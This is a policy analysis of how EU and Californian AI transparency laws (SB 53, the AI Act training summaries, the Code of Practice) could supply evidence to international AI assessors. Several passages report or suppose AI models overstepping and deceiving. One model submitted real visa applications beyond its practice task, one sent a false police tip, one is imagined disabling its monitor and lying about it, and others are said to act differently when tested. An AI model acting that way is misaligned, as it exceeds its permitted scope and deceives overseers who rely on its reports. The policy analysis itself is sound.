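# Mandated AI developer transparency as evidence for international AI assessments

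## Who assesses AI internationally, and what evidence they lack

Private companies build most of the leading AI models, and they hold most of the evidence about what those models can do and how they fail. Laws in the European Union, California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and China now require developers to provide or preserve some of that evidence by publishing documents, keeping technical records or reporting incidents to a public authority. Each law serves the government that passed it, so a government elsewhere that wants to know how dangerous a model is must rely on a few international assessments, which experts compile for many countries at once.

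International assessors review the evidence on AI for many governments but do not regulate anyone. They can read what is public and can only request the rest. Whether the new transparency laws improve their access depends on details such as which office receives a report and who that office may show it to.

### The assessors and their mandates

The newest international assessor of AI is a United Nations panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN General Assembly created it through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must give governments one summary report a year that is relevant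 to policy without prescribing any, and it may also issue thematic briefs.

The panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Its members may also consult outside experts informally, but the resolution does not let them demand documents from companies or governments. Military AI is outside the panel's remit.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

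The panel's pace is unusual. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke compares it with the bodies it is modelled on, whose assessment cycles take six to seven years for climate and three years for biodiversity. In both bodies, a plenary of member states sets the rules of procedure, and governments review drafts and approve the summaries. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI panel, so its experts must write their own. This gives them some freedom to decide how to handle confidential material, but it is unclear whether anyone would trust them with it. Oweke also counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company, which could make rival developers reluctant to share such material.

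The *International AI Safety Report* is older and narrower. World leaders mandated it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its secretariat is run by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers general-purpose AI, models that can perform many different tasks, and focuses on risks from the most capable ones, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The writers have full discretion over the content and recommend no policies.

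They too synthesise existing research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that reviewed the text before publication, so the writers do have contact with developers. But the companies choose what information to share in their reviews.

Governments have also linked their national AI institutes in a network through which the institutes can compare methods for testing models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the network among several venues for dialogue that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The network has no statute of its own, so it gives member institutes no powers beyond any they already have at home.

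A body that only reviews published research can still be strong. The climate panel works in much the same way, and the method suits a field in which universities and public agencies make many of the measurements. In AI, by contrast, the private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to a figure cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this work because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The "existing research" on AI is therefore largely what companies have decided to release.

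### Missing evidence, and evidence that developers made

Both assessors acknowledge this openly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its preliminary report that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. It notes that the law requires some disclosures, but finds that "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". It concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

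The *International AI Safety Report* gives more detail than the UN panel. Developers know which data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. Leading companies also have in-house systems that are more capable than any outsiders can use. The two accounts are not quite independent, because the UN panel cites the report for its own passage on the subject, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other.

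For biological weapons, for example, the best evidence on whether AI helps a would-be attacker comes from "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Because the real task is dangerous and often illegal to study, researchers use harmless stand-ins. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier studies found small effects or none, but that a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially, compared with the internet alone. Their source for the recent result is Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which the developer describes the model and its tests. Their chart of model performance on weapons-related benchmarks also relies on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They add that some evaluators give more detail than others, and some withhold results entirely because the material is sensitive.

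Developers' reports of cyberattacks are also hard to verify. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues repeat the figure and mark its source with an asterisk, which they use for work that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Outside researchers cannot recalculate the figure without the developer's logs.

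Even the number of AI users is uncertain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that OpenAI reports close to a billion weekly ChatGPT users and several other companies report hundreds of millions for their products, but no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. The Panel expects the economic and social effects of AI to remain hard to measure unless national statistical systems modernise and developers give them more access.

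Company evidence can still be accurate, and Anthropic's result on biological weapons did not flatter the company. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, including intellectual property and the security of their models, but note that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed work. The deeper problem is that an assessor sees only the results a company chose to publish and cannot tell what it left out.

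Secrecy does not explain every gap in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues distinguish gaps in scientific understanding from information that developers withhold. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and some models can tell a test from real use and act differently. A regulator with a developer's complete test records might therefore still lack reliable evidence of the model's behavior in use. Several of the open questions that the UN panel lists, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, also require evidence beyond any developer's files. Disclosure laws can realistically supply only test results, incident reports, descriptions of safeguards, and facts about models that the public has not seen.

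Bengio and colleagues, who considered evidence from before December 2025, thought it was too early to judge the EU and Californian rules in detail.

### Where legally required information sits

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer might publish a paragraph about the result in the system card and send a confidential summary to a government office. It would probably keep the full protocol and logs on its own servers, where officials may never ask for them. Disclosure laws create duties to publish information, to report it confidentially, and to keep records that officials may request. For an international assessor, the difference between these duties is one of the most important features of such laws.

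Assessors can read what a developer publishes without special permission, but the developer chooses the wording. Laws that require publication also tend to let developers remove trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The exact method for training a model is an obvious candidate. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once published, so companies fight hard for this exemption and legislators usually make some concession.

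Other material is held in regulator-held files, which are documents or reports that a developer gave to a public authority and that the public cannot read. California's incident reports are one example. An official who passes on such a file may be breaking the law unless a sharing clause covers the recipient. A sharing clause is a provision that names the bodies to which an authority may pass confidential information. If it names other regulators or the authorities of another state, it probably does not cover 40 scientists who serve in a personal capacity and represent no government.

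Developers must write some records and keep them up to date, but need not send them to anyone until a regulator asks. The EU's technical documentation largely works this way. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is entitled to request it, but if the office never does, no official will have read it. An assessor who wanted the documentation through official channels would need the regulator to request it and a clause allowing the regulator to share it. The duty still helps the assessor because it establishes that a certain document exists, and a developer finds it harder to refuse a request for a specific document than a general appeal for openness.

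### Four questions for each law

How much a given law can offer an international assessor comes down to four questions.

1. What does the law produce, and from whom? Several laws decide which models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. One operation is a FLOP. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while California's main duties begin above 10^26, ten times as much. A model under the line may yield no safety document at all, however capable it is.

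2. Who holds the result: the public, an authority or only the developer? The answer can differ for two documents about the same event.

3. Which rule lets the information reach an assessor, or stops it? Sometimes this is a sharing clause, sometimes an exemption from freedom-of-information law, and sometimes there is no rule at all and an official has to guess.

4. What makes the information accurate? A penalty for false statements may help, as may an outside audit or a second source to compare with. Without any of these, a legally required document can be as selective as a voluntary one. The starting point is not encouraging. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers still set their own thresholds for when a model is too risky to release, with no external verification, and Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether companies follow their published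 safety frameworks, partly because standardised audits do not exist. Confidentiality cuts both ways here. A developer may write more candidly for a regulator than for the public, since no competitor will read the file, but no independent expert will read it either, and a mistake in it can stand for years.

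## Documents that developers must publish

Laws in California and the European Union that require AI developers to publish documents are the most direct way for developers' information to reach an international report. The main difficulty is that these laws require the documents to contain so little.

### California's framework and transparency report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

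*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, its own account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A framework can therefore comply with the act without addressing mental health, jobs or discrimination.

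The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. national, international and industry standards
2. thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. mitigations based on those assessments
4. review of the assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use
5. use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updates to the framework, and what triggers them
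7. cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
8. critical safety incidents
9. internal governance
10. risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight

A developer must describe its "approaches" to using outside evaluators, but it could arguably comply by writing only that it consults them when it sees a need. The thresholds do not have to be numerical. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. It does not have to list the changes or keep the old text online.

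Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all the required information also meets the requirement.

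SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required annual independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the new law dropped the audits and removed requirements to disclose testing. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 simplified its disclosure requirements and required a lighter transparency report from frontier developers with revenue under $500 million.

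### A system card that does the minimum

An imaginary large frontier developer releases a model in 2026. Before the release, it compared how well two groups of volunteers did on a harmless task that stands in for growing a dangerous pathogen, one group with the model and one with only the internet. It also paid an outside firm to attack the model's safeguards for a week. Its system card contains only what SB 53 requires.

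| Statutory field | Text that would probably satisfy it | What an assessor could cite | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, contact, release date | An address, a form and a date | When the public got the model | How long staff had already used it |
| Languages and types of output | Two short lists | What the developer supports | How safeguards perform in each language |
| Intended uses and restrictions | A paragraph on permitted uses | The developer's rules | How often users break them |
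| Summary of risk assessments | The developer tested for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | That the tests took place | Number of volunteers, the task, whether safeguards were on |
| Summary of results | The model stayed below the developer's threshold for biological risk | The developer's conclusion | Scores for each group and the margin of error |
| Third-party evaluators | An outside firm tested the safeguards for a week | That outsiders took part | The firm's name, its access and its findings |
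| Other steps under the framework | A safety committee approved the release | That an internal review happened | Objections and conditions |

The assessor can report that the developer looked for biological risk and judged it acceptable. The developer does not publish how much the model helped the volunteers, which is what a government would want to know.

System cards can go well beyond this. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 includes the biological-weapons comparison that the *International AI Safety Report* relies on. Anthropic published that card in 2025, before SB 53 applied, and the act would not have required the comparison. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's public template requires user numbers, such as the OpenAI count of ChatGPT users that the UN panel cites. Much of the company evidence in the two international assessments thus goes beyond what these publication duties require, and a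 developer that became more cautious could withhold it and still comply.

California may still ask for more detail in frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat the level of detail as one of the choices the state has yet to make in implementing SB 53. They see the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and a framework that only restates good intentions would provide very little.

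### What a developer may black out

SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it in the published version, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

In the example above, the developer might publish its full pathogen study with the laboratory steps blacked out. It would then have to add a note explaining that experimental details were removed for public safety. The note can be vague, however, because the developer has to explain a redaction only as far as the concern behind it permits. The developer decides whether a ground for redaction applies and needs no official's prior approval. The redaction clause gives no outsider a right to see the full text.

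A developer can also redact only details that it wrote into the document. The act requires only summaries, so a developer can leave the laboratory steps out of its system card. On a plain reading, it has then redacted nothing, so it does not have to explain the omission and has no duty under this clause to keep the missing material. A redaction is more useful to an assessor than an omission, because it shows that a specific text exists and how long the developer must keep it.

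### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's main publication duty is in Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including providers of open-source models, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Unlike California, the EU prescribes a form, which is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

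The form opens with the provider's name and contact details, the model's name and version, any model it builds on, and the date it reached the EU market. For each type of data, such as text or images, the provider ticks one of three size bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so two models in it could differ ten-thousandfold. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and dates the most recent data. The next part goes through the sources:

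| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Yes or no, and the type of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Data scraped from websites | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
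| User data | Yes or no, the type of data, and a general description of any other services that supplied it |
| Data generated by other AI models | Names of models on the market; information about any others |
| Anything else | A narrative description |

Smaller companies may list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A final part covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The provider never has to give the exact mix of sources. The Commission weighed trade secrets when it designed the form, so providers tick two boxes for licensed data but give names and links for public datasets. In California, each developer weighs trade secrets itself for each document it publishes.

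The summary mainly serves copyright holders and others who want to enforce their rights, and it contains no safety test results. An assessor could still use it to learn how recent a model's training data is, which languages the data covers and whether it includes another model's output. The summary might also help with the common worry that a model scored well on a benchmark because the test questions were in its training data.

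The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by that date have until August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026. Large developers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 within days of the start date with only a very brief description of its data in the model card, and that Google did much the same with Gemini 3 in November.

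For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored five documents from other providers against 242 weighted questions, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. The document for Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, scored 93% for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 resembled the template but didn't claim to follow it, and scored 33%. Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

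Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and more documents appeared. AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the scoring method, reported mostly C grades for transparency and lower ones for usefulness in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them and the European Commission's *General FAQ* had promised rightsholders "detailed information" about scraped data. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used, which makes it hard to check whether particular test questions were in the data.

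By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lacked one. It gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The A grades went to small and open projects. The method treats the form's optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade does not establish that a summary breaks the law. In the original study, one person scored the summaries and another checked the scores, which is weaker than having two people score separately.

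The list also shows that the duty has an effect across borders. In August the group had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also graded documents from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. These documents give little detail, but they follow the same headings as the American ones. Few other safety-related documents from the two countries share the same headings.

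### What the Code of Practice adds

For risk assessments, the EU relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models write a safety framework and a Model Report on each model's risks. They send both to the AI Office, but the public gets much less information.

Measure 10.2 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must describe the results and mitigations at a high level, but signatories need not publish one for a model that the Code classes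 as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The full framework must estimate when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has already reached. Public summaries are likely to omit this estimate because Measure 10.2 does not specifically require it, although estimates from several companies would be very useful to an international assessor. Each updated framework must also contain a changelog of how and why it changed, which the public sees only if the signatory publishes it. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) only encourages signatories to consider disclosing the technical documentation that they all keep.

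Signing is only weakly associated with openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, found that signatories scored above the average of 40. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that also scored the documentation of 39 models, found almost no overall difference between signatories' models (27.6) and the rest (26.3). Signatories gave more information about use and deployment, but less about training data (45% against 51%) and about computing power and energy (6% against 17%). Its explanation is that a larger share of non-signatories' models have downloadable weights, and releasing weights requires some documentation anyway. The companies that signed may already have been more open before signing, at least about how customers should use their products.

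### Frameworks that are vague and keep changing

Safety frameworks predate both laws, so researchers have had time to grade them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, which is not a commitment an outsider could check.

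Nuclear power is a strict standard for a young industry, so a more useful benchmark is the 54% that a hypothetical company would score by adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion. Companies could therefore make their frameworks much more specific just by borrowing from each other. The study graded only written commitments, so a high score does not show that a company keeps them.

Legal deadlines seem to have produced longer documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU dates approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

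Developers also revise their frameworks, and readers can easily miss what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, using the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Developers had explained eight of these revisions in some form. Zhu checked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64% of the 392 material changes, they would not. The explanation named the general class of commitment in about half of those cases and gave no hint of the change in the rest.

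Across all twelve revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Developers' explanations of the changes were more likely to miss a weakening than a strengthening (70% against 52%). Google DeepMind, for instance, had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, and gave a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", but the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic's explanation of the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its framework left 58 of 86 material changes unclear, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

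Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models' codes agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced the change. The 64% figure is therefore less certain than the finding about the direction of change.

SB 53's duty to justify changes has had no visible effect on these omissions. The omission rate was 60% in the three explained revisions before the act took effect and 67% in the five after it, but these are too few cases to establish a trend. xAI published no explanation for a June 2026 revision with 44 material changes. This may not breach the act, because Zhu counts changes to single commitments, while the act refers to a material modification of the whole framework and does not define "material". Zhu proposes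 requiring developers to list each change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but not of version 3.0.

On nine occasions, developers changed the text of a document but kept the same web address or version label. Assessors who cite a framework in an international report should therefore give the date of access and keep a copy, because readers who look up the reference may find different commitments.

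### Whether published documents are enough

Whether published documents are enough evidence depends on the claim an assessor wants to make. One well-described experiment may support the claim that AI can substantially help a novice with part of a biological weapons task. Published documents can also support claims about what developers promise, because the published text is the promise. Any government can check a citation to a public source. SB 53 makes these documents somewhat more credible by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

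Comparing results is much harder. Two developers that each report a new model as below their threshold for biological risk may have chosen different thresholds, given volunteers different tasks and put different amounts of effort into bringing out the model's abilities. SB 53 does not require them to publish enough for readers to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies tend to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks but are weak on methods, reproducibility and third-party involvement. Its scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so an assessor would also have far more material on some companies than on others. Even one company's results may not be comparable over time. If Google DeepMind reported "below threshold" both before and after it removed the doubling example, the two reports could describe different findings.

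The claims are also hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, objects that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* describes what the law obtains as "disclosure of intentions". That is a reasonable description of many frameworks, but it understates the transparency report, which must summarise actual results.

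On balance, published documents are good evidence that a danger exists but poor evidence of its absence. They cannot yet support a ranking of developers by risk or claims about industry-wide trends. A common form for reporting risk results would help, although Blankvoort and colleagues found that summaries based on the EU's template still had quite different formats. The only form these two jurisdictions currently prescribe covers training data. Each developer designs its own form for reporting dangerous capabilities, the area where governments most need to compare models.

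## California's confidential incident reports and internal risk summaries

SB 53 also requires developers to send two kinds of confidential report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also summarise the catastrophic risks of using their own models inside the company, before or without release. An international assessor could use these reports to learn what has gone wrong at developers and what risks come from models that nobody outside those companies has used.

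### Which incidents count

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
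4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone died or was injured. The same applies if a model escapes from a test and reads another company's data. Such an intrusion might also count as a materialised catastrophic risk, but on the most natural reading only if it crossed the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

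Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if it causes no harm. It may also be the kind that interests assessors most, because tests before release can easily miss it. The developer still has to judge whether the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception, so it would probably not apply if a model hid its tracks during a test of its hacking skills.

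The best-known incidents of 2026 seem to fall outside SB 53's definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so SB 53 probably required no report, but Anthropic told the government anyway. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research group GovAI, notes that California officials also put OpenAI's intrusion into the software platform Hugging Face below the reporting threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that by the end of November, no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the state's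 definition. Cal OES may therefore have received very few incident reports, or none, in a year with dozens of incidents.

Legislators narrowed the definition to address opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists their changes, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". An earlier Assembly analysis describes a version of the bill in which the Attorney General, rather than Cal OES, would have run the reporting system. That version set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths. The final act is broader in this respect because its threshold is lower.

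### What a report contains

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, tells Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism that includes four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

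The list does not include the name of the model, the cause, the number of people affected or any logs. A developer could probably satisfy the list by reporting that on 3 March a model switched off the software monitoring it and lied about it, that this qualifies as deception, and that it happened during internal use. An assessor would learn from the report that such behaviour can happen, which is valuable, but not how often the model had the opportunity or how the behaviour was discovered.

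Cal OES could add questions to its form, because the statute sets only a minimum, but it is less clear that developers would have to answer them. The section expressly authorizes Cal OES to make regulations only to designate federal rules that can replace California's. It does not mention regulations that add to the contents of a report.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but discovery can come long after the incident itself. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. This was hardly a critical safety incident, but a developer could take just as long to discover a more serious one.

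In a letter quoted in the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), three business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked for more flexibility, objecting that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. Their objection is also a good argument for requiring a follow-up report. Under the act, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to. If it doesn't, the state's only record could be an account the developer wrote before it understood what had happened.

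When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This authority need not be Cal OES, and the text does not require it to be American, so for a danger in Australia it might well be Australian. Nothing else in the section suggests that a foreign authority could receive incident information directly, and this provision would help more with an emergency than with a scientific assessment. The text does not make entirely clear whether the developer must also file the ordinary report with Cal OES.

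Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from members of the public. Its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs everyone to a single confidential portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The act does not require Cal OES to investigate. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) criticizes state laws in general for requiring reports without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. The floor analysis estimated that the office's duties under the act would cost perhaps a few million dollars a year, which would not pay for many investigations of companies this large.

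### Summaries of risk from internal use

The internal-use summaries may be more useful to an assessor than the incident reports because they don't depend on an accident having happened. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, and giving others access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year to write code and do research without publishing a transparency report on it.

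Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing, and the act does not require the office's approval.

The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that assessed nothing in a given quarter would apparently have nothing to summarise. The developer's frontier AI framework should prevent this, since it must describe how the developer assesses internal-use risks and the developer must follow it. But if the framework is vague, the confidential file can contain as little information as the public one.

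The act also does not specify what a summary must contain. An assessor would want to know which model the developer is using, what work the model does, which company systems it can change and whether anyone checks its actions. The developer could instead write a page stating that it considered the risk of a model escaping oversight and found it acceptable.

Earlier versions of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the September 2025 amendments removed that requirement and had developers send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. This change hurt international assessors more than any other in the bill. The act requires developers to explain redactions and keep the full text only for documents they publish, not for the confidential summaries.

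The business groups still objected, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that cybercriminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. The security concern deserves some weight, because a collection of documents on weaknesses in several leading developers' controls would attract spies. But it is a better argument for careful storage and detailed access rules than for collecting nothing. Anthropic supported the bill, including the confidential summaries.

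### Who may receive the files

The act treats the two files quite differently once Cal OES has them.

| | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send them | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| When | Within 15 days of discovery | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Recipients in the sharing clause | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | None |
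| Limit on access | None specific to incident reports | Only personnel with a specific need to know |
| Public Records Act | Exempt | Exempt |

Under the sharing clause, the Attorney General or Cal OES "may" transmit incident reports to the listed recipients. They must first strongly consider risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The listed recipients do not include any foreign government or international body.

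If the UN panel asked Cal OES for an incident report, a lawyer for the office could refuse on the ground that the Legislature listed the permitted recipients and did not include the UN. Courts often presume that such a list excludes whatever it leaves out. Permission to send reports to four recipients would also have little point if the office could already send them to anyone. And it would be odd to require such care before sending a report to the Governor but none before sending it abroad.

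The panel's lawyer could reply that the clause doesn't forbid the state to share reports. The exemption from the Public Records Act only stops people from using that act to force their release. The Legislature knew how to restrict access, because it did so for internal-use files in the same section.

The restrictive reading seems stronger, and officials have another reason to follow it. Refusing the panel's request is legal under both readings, but agreeing to it may break the law under the restrictive one.

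California's general records law also makes sharing difficult in practice, because an agency that voluntarily gives an exempt record to a member of the public usually waives the exemption, and others can then demand the record. The law makes an exception for government agencies that agree to keep the record confidential. The UN panel does not obviously qualify. The secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* has a somewhat better argument, since a British government body helps to run it, but either body would have to keep the record out of its publications.

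The panel would have almost no case for access to the internal-use summaries. The sharing clause omits them, so even the Governor and the Legislature have no express right to receive them. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel who need to know. The text does not specify whose personnel, so staff of another agency might qualify, but an outside scientist writing a public report almost certainly would not.

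This limit may also apply to some incident reports, because it covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". A developer has to state whether an incident was associated with internal use, and answering "yes" could arguably bring the report under the stricter rule. The four listed recipients could probably still get the report, but the argument for voluntarily sharing it with anyone else would become much weaker for incidents that involve unreleased models.

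The omission of foreign governments is awkward because the act does not require the harm to happen in California or the United States. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm in their countries. If a Californian developer's model killed people in Brazil, Cal OES would have a report but no clear authority to send it to the Brazilian government.

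### Indirect routes to an assessor

A federal agency is the most obvious intermediary. Cal OES may send an incident report to any part of the federal government, and the act sets no conditions on what the recipient does with it. Federal law would then decide whether the agency could show the report to another government's AI institute or to an international assessor. But Cal OES would have to choose to send the report, and the agency would need a legal basis and a reason to pass it on. Relations between California and the federal government are also poor. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, Governor Gavin Newsom blames the lack of federal action on "a failure of leadership" by the President and Congressional leaders. Internal-use summaries cannot be shared this way unless federal staff somehow count as personnel with a need to know.

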